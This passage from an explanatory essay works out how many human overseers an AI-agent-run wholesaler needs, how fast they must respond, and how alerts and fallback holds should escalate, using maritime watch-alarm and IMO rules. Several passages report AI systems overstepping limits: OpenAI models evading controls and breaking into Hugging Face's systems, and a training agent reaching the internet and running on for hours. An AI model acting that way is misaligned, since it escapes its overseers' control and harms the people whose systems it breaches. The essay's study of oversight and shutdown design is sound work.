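At four cases an hour, adding a second overseer cuts the mean wait by 95%, because someone is usually free to take a new case. A manager may be tempted to remove one of the two because each is busy with cases only 40% of the time, but that would bring back the longer wait.

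The mean wait of 48 minutes is a rough estimate. It would be 24 minutes if every case took exactly 12 minutes, and longer than 48 if handling times varied more than the model assumes. The queue would also take many hours to build up to its average length. Even so, one overseer is not a good choice for a firm that can lose 200 euros a minute.

A more serious problem is that the formula works only if any overseer can take any case. Suppose one overseer knows the parts trade and the other knows the software, each gets half of the cases, and neither can help the other. The mean wait then rises from 2.3 minutes to 8, and the share of cases that wait more than ten minutes rises from 8% to 24%. Teaching each overseer the simpler half of the other's job would reduce the waits somewhat without hiring anyone.

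### From posts to people

Keeping two overseers on duty around the clock means filling two posts for 168 hours a week each. Suppose one person spends 35 hours a week on post, with the rest of the working week taken up by breaks, handovers and training. If that person works 44 weeks a year, with the other eight going to leave, illness and longer courses, they spend 35 × 44 = 1,540 hours a year on post. Each post needs 168 × 52 = 8,736 hours a year, so it takes about 5.7 people to fill.

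Shipping companies also employ more than three people per post, although three officers can keep a watch going if each stands eight hours a day, seven days a week. The STCW convention normally requires at least 77 hours of rest in any seven days, which leaves up to 91 for work, far more than most office staff would accept. After their time aboard, seafarers go home for weeks or months while others take their place.

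Because 5.7 is an average, a small team will sometimes be short of people even if its yearly total is right. If the firm rounds up to six people and two are away in the same week, the remaining four each have to work 42 hours on post.

*MGN 703* (2024), guidance from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) for small, remotely steered unmanned workboats, recommends that operators overlap their watches so that the person leaving can brief the next one properly. Rest breaks should include fresh air and natural light, and should not interfere with safe operation. Breaks need planning when only two overseers are on duty. If each takes a half-hour break during an eight-hour shift and nobody covers for them, the firm has a single overseer for one hour of every shift.

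If a company temporarily can't provide the minimum crew, the MCA expects it to have procedures for putting the vessel into a safe state until it can. Firms should copy this rule. When an overseer is ill and nobody can replace them, the example firm's agents could keep selling at prices a person has already checked, but stop changing prices and buying stock. The firm's staffing document should say what the agents must stop doing when a post is empty, because otherwise they will carry on with fewer people watching.

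### Checking what nobody referred

These results don't include time for checking routine decisions. Suppose the firm's 200 agents make 2,400 routine decisions an hour, as in the earlier calculation, and overseers check 1% of them at a minute each. That takes 24 minutes an hour, or 0.4 of a person. The total workload rises from 0.8 to 1.2, which is more than one overseer can handle, no matter how long customers are willing to wait.

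Two overseers could do the checking when no case is waiting. This might also keep them alert, and the Code says that watchkeeping duties should be designed with attentiveness in mind. But if they check only in quiet moments, checking will be the first task they drop when they get busy. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, careful review hardly increased as the amount of code grew. It would be safer to put checking on the roster and assign it to a specific person.

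Even then, a random sample would be a poor way to catch the pricing error. If one agent makes 12 decisions an hour and all are wrong, a 1% sample will take an average of 8 hours and 20 minutes to include one. By then the error will have cost 100,000 euros. To cut that average to one hour, overseers would have to check 200 decisions an hour, which would keep more than three people busy.

Random checks are better for estimating how often the agents make mistakes. To catch fast, expensive errors, the firm would do better with a simple program, outside the agents' control, that compares each price with the supplier's invoice and alerts a person if the firm is selling at a loss. Those alerts would probably add only slightly to the four cases an hour.

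### A reserve for emergencies

An overseer who is handling an emergency can't take other cases. Jung and colleagues argue that a person who is steering one ship can't also monitor the others, because steering takes full concentration. If one of the example firm's two overseers is on the phone to the bank about a fraud, the other has to handle all four cases an hour, and waits begin to grow towards the 48-minute average. So a firm that needs two people for ordinary cases needs access to a third.

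Jung and colleagues worked out what such a reserve could look like ashore. For a centre that runs ships with nobody on board, they suggest at least four people on duty: a fleet supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator. Their example for four ferries on a short route has eleven. Four are senior navigators, because all the ferries dock at the same time and each needs one to steer it. A fifth stands by in case of an emergency or a sudden illness. The other six are two people who monitor the ships, two engineers, the supervisor and the administrator.

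The centre needs four navigators to steer because the timetable has ferries docking at the same time. If they docked one after another, one or two navigators could be enough. In the same study, a centre for six small container ships needs fewer people to steer because no more than two ships are expected to dock or leave at once. A firm can also reduce the number of people it needs by not letting its agents update all prices, pay all suppliers and close the accounts in the same hour.

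The MUNIN project also assumed a reserve, described in *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014). Every 30 ships would have five regular operators and a relief operator, whose workstation could take another six ships. The group would also have a supervisor, an engineer, a captain and a room for handling difficult situations. Four of the nine people would therefore have no ships of their own in normal operation.

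A reserve adds proportionally fewer staff at a large centre, where more operators share it. One relief operator for five operators adds 20%, while one reserve overseer for the example firm's two adds 50%. Keeping that third person on duty day and night raises the number of employees from about 11 to 17. Having them on call at home costs less, but only works if the firm can wait for them to be woken and get to a screen.

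The reserve also has to stay available. If the third overseer routinely helps with ordinary cases, the firm will get used to very short waits. Managers may then let the number of cases rise until all three people are always needed. The reserve would be better assigned work that can stop at once, such as checking samples or updating procedures.

### If cases double, or twenty arrive at once

Suppose the firm grows, or its agents get worse, and eight cases an hour reach a person instead of four. One overseer can finish only five an hour, so the backlog grows by three cases an hour and reaches about 24 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Two overseers can keep up, but the mean wait rises to 21 minutes. Three give almost the same service as two did at four cases an hour, so doubling the cases requires only one more overseer on duty.

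Doubling the handling time causes more long waits than doubling the number of cases. With four cases an hour at 24 minutes each, the workload is again 1.6, but with three overseers, 15% of cases wait more than ten minutes, compared with 9% when the number of cases doubles. The overseers are just as busy, but each takes longer to become free. Firms should watch for this, because as agents improve, the cases they still refer may well be the hard ones.

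The formula doesn't work when cases share a cause. Suppose a faulty update produces 20 cases at once, while the usual four an hour keep arriving. If all the overseers are free at the start and work through the cases one by one, the last of the 20 waits about 3 hours and 48 minutes with one overseer, 1 hour and 48 minutes with two, and 68 minutes with three. One overseer would need about 20 hours to clear the whole backlog, and two would need a little over three. The firm would need eleven people on duty to open the last of the 20 within ten minutes.

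Keeping eleven overseers at their desks for a fault that may happen twice a year would cost much more than making sure that someone recognises the 20 cases as one problem. For ships, the Code says there should be no more than one alert for each situation, if practicable. If the example firm's software groups the cases by product or by the agent that produced them, an overseer may see within minutes that they all come from the same update. One person can then restore the previous version while another deals with customers who can't wait. But software that merges two separate faults into one alert may hide the more serious one.

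### What sets the lower limit

These figures are illustrative, and a real firm would have to measure its own case rate and handling times before using the formula. The method is more useful than the results because it shows how much each fact about a firm affects the answer.

A firm's size hardly matters by itself. A firm with ten times the revenue but the same four cases an hour still needs two overseers for its queue. If a larger firm does have more cases, it needs fewer people per case, provided they can stand in for each other. With 20 cases an hour, six such overseers would keep the share of long waits at about 5%, while five separate firms with four cases an hour each would need ten overseers in total.

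If better screens and clearer reports cut handling time from 12 minutes to 6, a single overseer's mean wait falls from 48 minutes to 4, and about 15% of cases wait more than ten minutes. A second overseer would do slightly better, but adding a second post means paying almost six more people every year. A firm that wants to run with few people should probably spend money on reducing handling time first.

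The number of people needed also depends on how much delay the firm can tolerate. Four cases an hour for a week add up to about 134 hours of work. If every case could wait until the next working day, 4.5 people could do all of it in office hours, provided they were never idle. Opening most cases within ten minutes, day and night, takes 11.3 people for the same work, or 17 if a reserve is always available. The firm could also reduce staffing by closing its shop outside working hours, since a post open 60 hours a week needs only two people.

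## Setting response times

With two overseers on duty, a case at the example firm waits 2.3 minutes on average before anyone opens it. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the damage grows and how long the overseer then takes to understand and fix the problem.

IMO expects companies to give crew and remote operators "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation, assume responsibility and take control, but the Code does not specify a time in seconds or minutes. The Code defines overriding a system as taking over a function that is under autonomous or remote operation. For navigation, the override should be immediate and independent. The controls therefore have to respond at once, but companies should still give the person using them as much time as the situation requires.

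A single response time would have been hard to choose. Two ships approaching each other from four nautical miles apart may have eight minutes to respond, while some operators in the Trondheim ferry experiment had 20 seconds. A ship that can't stay within its operational envelope should enter a fallback state, and IMO does not require a person to react first.

### Comparing the response with the harm

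At the very least, "ample time" has to mean that a person can finish before the harm becomes unacceptable. IMO doesn't put this into a formula, but a firm can:

detection + waiting + understanding + action < time to unacceptable harm

Detection runs from the start of the fault to the alert, and waiting runs from the alert until a person opens it. Understanding is the time that person needs to work out what is wrong and what to do. Action ends when the remedy takes effect, which may be after the person clicks a button. If the total of these four times can't be brought below the limit, the system must make itself safe without waiting for anyone.

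Suppose the example firm decides that it can afford to lose 5,000 euros on one pricing error. If the error loses 200 euros a minute, the firm has 25 minutes to stop it. A program outside the agents' control compares every price with the supplier's invoice every 5 minutes, so it detects an error within 5 minutes. Understanding the error and acting on it together take 12 minutes on average, as in any other case. The last row of the table uses the same assumptions about random arrivals and handling times as the queueing formula.

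| | One overseer | Two overseers | Automatic hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Average wait | 48 min | 2.3 min | none |
| Understanding and action | 12 min | 12 min | none |
| Average total | 65 min | about 19 min | 5 min |
| Average loss | 13,000 euros | about 3,900 euros | at most 1,000 euros |
| Errors that exceed the limit | 72% | 25% | none, if the hold works |

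One overseer is too slow. Two meet the limit on average, but one pricing error in four would still cost the firm more than 5,000 euros, because the average combines these slow responses with many quick ones. A manager who set the limit at 5,000 euros because a larger loss would be unacceptable should not accept a 25% chance that an error causes one.

Hiring more overseers would not solve this. A third would lower the share of pricing errors that exceed the 20-minute limit from 25% to about 20%, and an unlimited number would still leave 19%, because some errors take more than 20 minutes even when somebody opens them at once. If every error took exactly 12 minutes to handle, only about 10% would exceed the limit with two overseers. The firm needs to know how much its handling times vary as well as their average.

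### Cheaper ways to save time

The overseer can stop the loss before understanding its cause. If it takes two minutes to open the alert and withdraw the product from sale, the average total time with two overseers falls to about 9 minutes, and only 4% of errors exceed the limit. The overseer can then spend the other ten minutes finding out what happened. This isn't enough for the firm with one overseer, where the alert still waits 48 minutes in the queue.

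In that queue, overseers take cases in order, which makes little sense when an alert costs 200 euros a minute. IMO wants operators to be able to tell which of several alerts is most urgent. A single overseer who always dropped a routine refund to deal with a pricing error would need 17 minutes on average, slightly less than two overseers who took cases in order. But this works only if the overseer isn't already dealing with something equally urgent or taking a break.

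Slow detection can cancel the benefit of a quick response. Random checks of 1% of decisions would take more than eight hours on average to find the error, however many people were waiting for alerts.

A firm can also slow the harm down. It could cap how many brake discs the shop sells in an hour, or hold unusually large orders for an hour before the warehouse ships them. If a cap halved the loss to 100 euros a minute, the firm would have 50 minutes to respond instead of 25. Such delays matter most for irreversible actions. Once money has reached a fraudster's account, a fast response may be useless, so the time to harm is close to zero and the check has to come before the payment.

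### How long people need to understand a situation

The 12 minutes are an invented average, and the time needed for understanding is probably the hardest part to estimate. Experiments with cars give some idea of how much response times vary. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, but times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds. When the drivers had been reading a magazine, the median rose to about 6 seconds. A designer who allowed only the median time would give half the drivers too little time.

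Regaining full control can take longer than taking the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after an automated car handed back control. Similarly, participants in the ferry experiment who had 60 seconds always took over in time but did not always keep a safe distance.

These times are best read as a lower bound for an AI-run firm. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters on the road, but an overseer who opens an alert about a brake disc sees a price and has to work out what several agents did over the past hour from records those agents wrote. Some of that work takes minutes, even for an alert overseer.

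In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got around their controls during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring of models in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the highest-priority alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

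The 30 minutes are a deadline, not a measurement of how long people need. Still, if three teams of experts get 30 minutes, the example firm's 12 seem optimistic for a difficult case. The better part of OpenAI's rule is that when the time runs out, the team stops the activity without having to prove that something is wrong, so uncertainty leads to a pause instead of a longer investigation.

The example firm could copy this with a timer. If nobody has confirmed the price within ten minutes of the alert, the program withdraws the product. The error then lasts at most 15 minutes and costs at most 3,000 euros, even if the overseers are busy, asleep or undecided. The timer has to start with the alert, because a timer that starts when an overseer opens the alert would not limit how long the alert waits in a queue.

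### The time to decide and the time to stop

A fast shutdown system saves little time if people are slow to use it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing.

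The design also appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop a particular program. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the infrastructure stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

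For the example firm, a pricing error would cost about 117 euros during a 35-second halt and 6,000 euros, which is already over the limit, during a 30-minute decision. Shortening the decision by one minute would save more than cutting the halt from 35 seconds to zero.

An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced the 35-second halt, shows how far apart the two times can be. An AI agent in training reached the internet, which it was not supposed to do. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

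Detection and waiting together took 15 minutes, so most of the delay came after a person knew about the alert. A faster switch would have helped a lot if staff spent that time looking for a way to end the run, but little if they spent it investigating. A firm should record when staff decide to stop a run separately from when it stops, because otherwise it won't know whether to buy a better switch or write a clearer rule.

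At the example firm's rate of loss, two and a half hours would cost 30,000 euros. A report that measured response time by acknowledgement would have shown only three minutes, an excellent result, which is a good reason not to measure it that way.

According to 日本時事新聞, if OpenAI's monitoring now detects that a model has reached the internet during research, the system pages security staff and stops the job without waiting for a person to decide. This fits the rule, since a capable model can do a lot online in 30 minutes. But the September run was also supposed to stop automatically, so a firm can't count an automatic stop as a safeguard until it has seen the stop work.

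American politicians have been arguing about who should hold such a switch. One bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, while another would leave the switch with the companies, according to Stan. A government order may help if a company refuses to act, but it is unlikely to be the fastest route, because an official first has to learn about the problem and understand it. Experts consulted by Bloomberg doubted that a switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. A wholesaler that rents its agents from several suppliers has the same problem on a smaller scale.

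### Which stops can be automatic

Frequent false alerts are the main argument against automatic holds, and how much they matter depends on what a hold costs. Suppose that, until a person looks at the alert, withdrawing one brake disc from sale loses the firm 1 euro a minute, while leaving it on sale at a wrong price loses 200. The automatic hold would then break even with 199 false alerts for every real one.

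If closing the whole shop loses 50 euros a minute, though, an automatic closure saves money only when there are fewer than four false alerts for each real one. It makes sense to automate the narrow holds and leave the broad ones to a person, unless the possible harm is so large that the firm would rather risk closing by mistake. Someone still has to release each narrow hold afterwards, so 199 false alerts would add a lot of cases to the queue.

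### Fallback states for a firm

A hold on a brake disc is a small fallback state. IMO expects companies to define procedures in advance for entering and recovering from each fallback state, and to be able to test them. A ship may have several fallback states for different failures, and if the risks are high enough, more than one independent state should be available at any time. The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters one. It should also raise an alert if it needs to enter one but can't, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI's training run.

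Under the Code, a ship is unsafe if it is outside its operational envelope and not in a fallback state. If the fallback state fails, contingency plans apply. For the example firm, the contingency plan would be a phone call asking the web host to take the shop offline.

The table gives some fallback states that the firm might define, and the harm each could do.

| Fallback state | What it limits | Harm it can cause | How long it might last |
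|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one product | Sales at a wrong price | A garage can't get a part it needs | Days |
| Return all prices to the last checked level | Errors across the catalogue | Sales at a loss if suppliers have raised their prices | About a day |
| Stop payments | Fraud and double payments | Suppliers charge late fees or hold back deliveries | Until the next invoices are due |
| Refuse new orders | Most new losses | The firm loses all its sales | Hours |
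| Stop every agent | Faults that nobody understands yet | Tasks stay half finished and customers get no replies | As short as possible |

The second row uses the "last checked level" because if the software froze prices as they were, the 40-euro brake disc would stay on sale for 4 euros and the firm would keep losing 200 euros a minute. Holding the current state is safe only if that state was already safe. A ship on a collision course has the same problem if its fallback is to hold course and speed.

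### Harm from stopping

Stopping is rarely free of risk at sea. A ship that shuts down its engine drifts, and one that anchors in a busy channel becomes an obstacle. If the wind carries a drifting ship at two knots towards rocks two nautical miles away, somebody has an hour to restart the engine or send a tug. The fallback state has extended the time before harm from minutes to an hour, but a person still has to act.

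IMO recognises this danger. It says a company should assess the risks of each fallback state and show that the state keeps things from getting worse, including for other ships and the marine environment. The state itself should not create an intolerable risk. An AI-run firm can apply the same test by asking how long each state remains safe and who will act before that time is up.

Stopping every agent at once is probably the worst option for the example firm. One agent might have charged a customer but not yet told the warehouse to ship the part. Another might be warning buyers that a batch of brake discs is cracking, and those messages should go out even if everything else stops. The firm would do better to let agents finish certain tasks, or at least to keep a list of the tasks left unfinished.

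A partial stop can also create new problems. If purchasing stops but the shop keeps selling, the firm will soon take orders for parts it doesn't have. If refunds stop but returns continue, customers will have neither the part nor the money. The agents depend on each other, so the firm has to choose combinations of functions that can safely stop together.

Stopping can seriously disrupt a company's work, even when the company wants to stop. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused the research jobs in which its advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still waiting in August. A firm could restart its agents in the same way, starting with the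 functions whose absence does the most harm and whose behaviour is easiest to check.

### Losing the connection

Everything so far assumes the overseers can reach the agents. A ship that sails out of data coverage may leave its operational envelope even if all its machinery works. If it loses communication after a security incident, IMO expects it to enter a suitable fallback state and stay there until people regain secure contact and control.

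A firm can lose contact in more ordinary ways. The overseers' internet connection may fail, or the service that checks their passwords may go down, while the agents carry on in a data centre elsewhere. Nobody can then send a stop order, so the agents' systems have to react to the lost connection. For example, the overseers' console could send a signal every minute, and the firm's systems could block new prices and purchases if the signals stop. OpenAI explains that it chose a strict version of this for its research, in which Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails.

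The strict version is expensive for a shop, because a console that works 99.5% of the time is still down for about 44 hours a year, and most of those hours would pass without any serious fault. The firm could wait ten minutes before starting the fallback, so that the shortest outages wouldn't trigger it. But no overseer can respond during those ten minutes, so they count as waiting time in the inequality. The firm can accept that delay for pricing errors, because the automatic hold doesn't need an overseer, but probably not for large payments.

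A working connection can be dangerous if the wrong person is using it. The company should have a separate way to cut off a remote operations centre's communications and control if attackers compromise it, and should reconnect the centre only after confirming that it is secure. In an AI-run organization, an attacker with an overseer's password could similarly raise the agents' limits or approve a false supplier.

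Orders to restart need more protection than orders to stop. A false order to stop costs the example firm some sales, while a false order to restart or raise a limit could cost far more. The firm could let any overseer stop the agents with one click but require a second person to confirm a restart. An attacker with one overseer's password could still stop the agents, but would need a second person's password to take the money in the firm's bank account.

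## Deciding who is called, and what happens if nobody answers

An automatic hold can take a mispriced brake disc off sale, but a person still has to find out why the price was wrong. The overseer on duty may be asleep, ill or on the phone to the bank, so the firm needs an escalation plan. The plan sets out what triggers a call, who receives it, how long that person has to respond, and what the system does if they don't. Ships have used such plans for decades, with some of the intervals specified to the second.

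### The watch alarm on a ship's bridge

Most seagoing cargo ships carry a watch alarm, which tests whether the officer on the bridge can still respond. The sequence comes from IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), also known as resolution MSC.128(75). After each reset, the alarm stays silent for a period that the master sets at between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't reset it in time, four things happen:

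| 3-minute setting | 12-minute setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 12:00 | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 3:15 | 12:15 | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 3:30 | 12:30 | An alarm sounds where the backup officer or master is |
| 5:00 | 14:00 | An alarm sounds for other crew who can take corrective action |

On larger ships the last interval can last up to three minutes, because the backup officer needs time to reach the bridge. Ships that don't carry passengers may sound the last two alarms together, which brings help sooner but wakes more people.

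The officer can reset the alarm with a single action, but only from a place with a proper view of the sea, so nobody can silence it from a cabin. Holding the button down does not extend the silent period. Only the master can change that period or switch the system off. The bridge may also have an emergency button that an officer who is awake but needs help can press to call the others immediately.

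The 2002 standard included an automatic mode, in which the alarm ran only while the autopilot was on, so it would not sound if an officer collapsed while steering by hand. Lloyd's Register, a classification society, reports that IMO later advised ships not to use this mode because it conflicts with SOLAS.

The alarm's silent period has to be shorter than the time it takes for harm to occur. One Japanese tanker, with its alarm set to seven minutes, ran onto a reef less than seven minutes after its master dozed off. The crew later changed the setting to three minutes. At the example firm, two overseers in the same room would probably notice if one of them fell asleep. A watch alarm is more useful when one of them is on a break or when they work from home.

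### The engineers' alarm

Many ships leave the engine room unattended for part of the day. If a machine develops a fault, an alarm sounds in the engine room or its control room. If nobody acknowledges it there within a set time of at most five minutes, a second alarm calls the engineers in their quarters, according to IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009). If nobody acknowledges a fire detection alarm within two minutes, the fire alarm summons the crew.

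An engineer who goes down alone to look at the fault has to reset another timer, the personnel alarm, at least every 30 minutes. It gives a warning three minutes before the time runs out. If the engineer still doesn't reset it, it alerts the bridge or the officers' quarters.

Canada's *Marine Machinery Regulations* (1990) require that, on ships with unattended engine rooms, the switch that selects which engineer's cabin gets the alarm always connects to at least one, so the on-call list can never be empty. Machinery must also shut down automatically if a serious malfunction presents an immediate danger. But the main propulsion may shut down automatically only if continuing to run could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion, presumably because losing propulsion also endangers the ship.

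The watch alarm tests the officer at regular intervals even if nothing is wrong, while the engineers' alarm tests a person only after a fault. Someone who can't respond can't report the problem either, so both alarms call someone else if nobody answers. An AI-run firm needs both kinds. If it tests overseers only after a fault, one who falls asleep at two in the morning may go unnoticed until the first alert at four, and the firm then loses several minutes finding a replacement.

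### Why a reset doesn't prove attention

Watch alarms can fail even when switched on. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *For Prevention of Accidents Caused by Dozing Watchkeepers* (2023) covers 45 accidents on cargo ships and tankers. The watch alarm was on in 34 of the ships but did not sound in 33 of those. In 16 cases, a motion sensor had probably registered a sleeping person's movements as activity. In another nine, the accident probably happened before the alarm's silent period ended. Two ships had something covering the sensor.

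These numbers show that a person can reset a watch alarm while asleep. They can't be used to estimate how often the alarms fail overall, because the sample leaves out ships whose alarm woke the officer in time.

A moving object can keep a motion-sensing alarm from sounding while the person on watch sleeps. In November 2023, a deckhand fell asleep while steering the towing vessel Cindy B up the Columbia River, and its barge hit a dock, causing about $6 million in damage. The alarm didn't sound because a radio microphone was swinging in front of the motion sensors, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Deckhand Asleep at Helm Led to Dock Contact* (2024).

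A button is only somewhat better than a motion sensor, because someone can press it without being fully awake. After two freight trains collided in Georgia in 1990, investigators suspected that one of the drivers had reset a similar device by reflex, without fully waking up. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), the NTSB called for research into devices that require a driver to think before resetting them. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) reports that the agency was still warning that drivers could reset these devices with actions that did not show they were paying attention.

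A more demanding test has its own drawbacks. The NTSB also noted that earlier devices interfered with the driver's work and that drivers often tampered with them. Likewise, if an overseer has to solve a puzzle every five minutes, someone will eventually write a script to solve it.

The test should therefore be part of the job. IMO allows other equipment to reset a watch alarm if it can register both physical activity and mental alertness. At the example firm, judging a sampled decision would count as a reset, but moving a mouse would not. Two overseers who share 24 checks an hour each do one every five minutes on average, so ten minutes without a check or any progress on a case would be a reason to call someone. Some of the samples would have to contain a known error, because otherwise an overseer could pass the test by approving everything.

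### How IMO's Code ranks and distributes alerts

The 2009 alerts code divides alerts into four priorities. An emergency alarm means immediate danger to life or to the ship, and an alarm means someone must attend to a condition and act immediately. A warning signals a condition that may become dangerous if nobody acts, and a caution signals anything else out of the ordinary.

Chapter 13 of the Code for autonomous ships builds on this system. IMO wants each situation to raise only one alert where practicable, alerts to be ranked by urgency, and each alert to contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence an alert about it, but other stations may display the alert and should show what that operator has done. This reduces the risk that two people each assume the other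 is dealing with the alert.

The master keeps access to the alerts at all times. An operator who has to take control of one ship in an emergency can pass the other ships' alerts to another station, but this helps only if someone there is free to receive them.

Treating any abnormal condition on more than one ship as an alarm makes sense. A small navigation error on one ship may come from a faulty sensor, but the same error on three ships probably has a common cause that could spread to the rest of the fleet. Similarly, five unrelated products at the example firm that are each 3% too cheap should rank above one product that is 20% too cheap.

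Some of the Code's other alerts come before anything has gone wrong, such as when a backup is lost or a critical system is about to exceed its limits. A firm could copy both. For example, if the third overseer, the firm's reserve, doesn't answer a test call at the start of the night, the two on duty should know before they need help.

### Who raises the alarm

In the simplest design, agents call a person whenever they are unsure. That would miss the pricing error, so at least some triggers have to come from measurements that the agents neither make nor control.

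The rules for ships follow this principle. Under the 2009 code, required alarms should be functionally independent of the systems that control the ship, or have equivalent redundancy. For autonomous ships, the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. A separate function or a person should also be able to supervise the software that monitors the ship's stability and detect if that software fails.

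The example firm could use several independent sources:

- supplier invoices, to find products on sale below cost;
- the bank's own record of payments, to compare with what the agents have reported;
- the warehouse contractor's stock count;
- the number of orders for each product, which rises quickly if a price is much too low.

As with the fire detectors, one source can also be enough for a small action, while a larger one requires two. A price below the invoice is enough reason to withdraw one product, because doing so does little harm if the alert is false. A program should require a second sign, such as a surge in orders, before it closes the whole shop.

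An independent check can fail too, and the absence of alerts can then be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. IMO wants alert systems to fail safely as far as practicable, so that a broken detection circuit sets off an alarm. Similarly, an alert should go off if the program that compares prices with invoices hasn't finished a round in the last ten minutes.

People outside the control room can also report problems. Customers and colleagues noticed many of Claudius's mistakes, and the baristas in Stockholm noticed Mona's. The warehouse staff who pack 300 brake discs in an hour may notice the problem before any program detects it. They need an equivalent of the bridge's emergency button, such as a phone number that reaches an overseer directly, not an AI agent.

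### An escalation plan for the example firm

A firm can use IMO's four priorities as its levels. The triggers and times in this table are invented, but they fit the firm's limit of 5,000 euros for a single pricing error.

| Level | Trigger | Who gets the call | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Caution | An agent refers a routine case, such as a large refund | The next free overseer | 1 hour | The agent takes no action and tells the customer to expect a delay; the case moves to level 2 |
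| 2. Warning | The stock count doesn't match the records, or an agent wants to buy an unusual quantity | The overseer responsible for purchasing | 30 minutes | Purchases of that product stop; the person in command gets the case |
| 3. Alarm | A product is on sale below cost | The overseer responsible for pricing; the other overseer after 3 minutes; the reserve after 6 | 10 minutes | The product comes off sale; the case moves to level 4 |
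| 4. Emergency alarm | Three products are on sale below cost at once, the bank reports a payment the agents did not, or nobody has answered a level 3 alarm or a watch alarm | The person in command, everyone else on duty, the reserve and a director, all at once | 5 minutes | Purchasing stops and the shop sells only what is in stock; if new faults keep appearing, it closes |

At level 4, as soon as the alarm goes off, the system stops payments and returns every product to the last price a person checked, without waiting for the deadline. If three products each lose 200 euros a minute, the firm loses 3,000 euros in the five minutes it may take to detect the problem, and waiting another five minutes would double that.

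The one-hour deadline for level 1 is long enough that, with two overseers on duty, only about one case in 1,800 should miss it, or one every two to three weeks. If two cases miss it in one night, someone probably isn't working or far more cases are arriving than usual.

At level 3, a reserve who gets the call after six minutes has four minutes left. That is enough for someone awake and at a screen, but not for someone who has to get out of bed. The automatic withdrawal limits the loss in either case, so a reserve asleep at home is there mainly to deal with the aftermath.

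Adding names to the list helps less if the people on it are likely to miss calls for the same reason. If three people each answer nine calls out of ten in time, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one call in a thousand. All three will miss a call more often if one phone network failure can cut them all off, or if they are all at the same event on a public holiday. The firm should use at least two ways of reaching people and avoid relying on people who are likely to be unavailable at the same time.

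Whoever gets the call also needs the authority and the access to act on it. The watch alarm calls a backup officer or the master, either of whom can take over the ship. A director who answers at level 4 but has no password for the web shop can do little but call someone else. If the person in command doesn't answer within five minutes, command should pass to the next person on a written list, who should already know about this arrangement.

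The timer should keep running after someone clicks "seen". On a ship, acknowledging an alarm stops the noise, but the light stays on until someone has fixed the fault. OpenAI's September training run continued for more than two hours after someone had acknowledged the alert. At the example firm, the level 3 timer should stop only when someone has corrected or confirmed the price.

### Telling people outside the firm

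Some calls have to go to outsiders, and the order should depend on who can still prevent harm. If money has gone to a fraudster, the firm should call the bank first, because the bank may be able to stop the transfer. If a batch of brake discs is cracking, the firm should first warn the garages that bought them. A supplier who has received a mistaken order for 500 discs can usually cancel it at little cost before loading the truck.

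Regulators give firms more time. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has given developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law does not apply to a wholesaler that only rents its AI agents.

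The EU's rule is broader but has little effect so far. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the deadlines are two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft guidance of September 2025 is meant for both providers and the firms that use their systems.

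According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the reporting duty was to apply from August 2026. But the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so firms probably have nothing to report yet. Even once those rules apply, the duty would not cover the example firm's pricing agents.

A general law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is more likely to affect the example firm. If an agent sends one customer's details to another customer, the firm must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours.

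The 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the breach, and include weekends. If an overseer notices a leak at 11 p.m. on Friday and leaves a note for the director, who reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, only 14 hours are left. A cautious firm would therefore put the director's phone number in the plan. It is less clear when a firm becomes aware of a leak that only its agents have noticed, so the cautious choice is to count from the agent's first record of it.

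### Too many alarms

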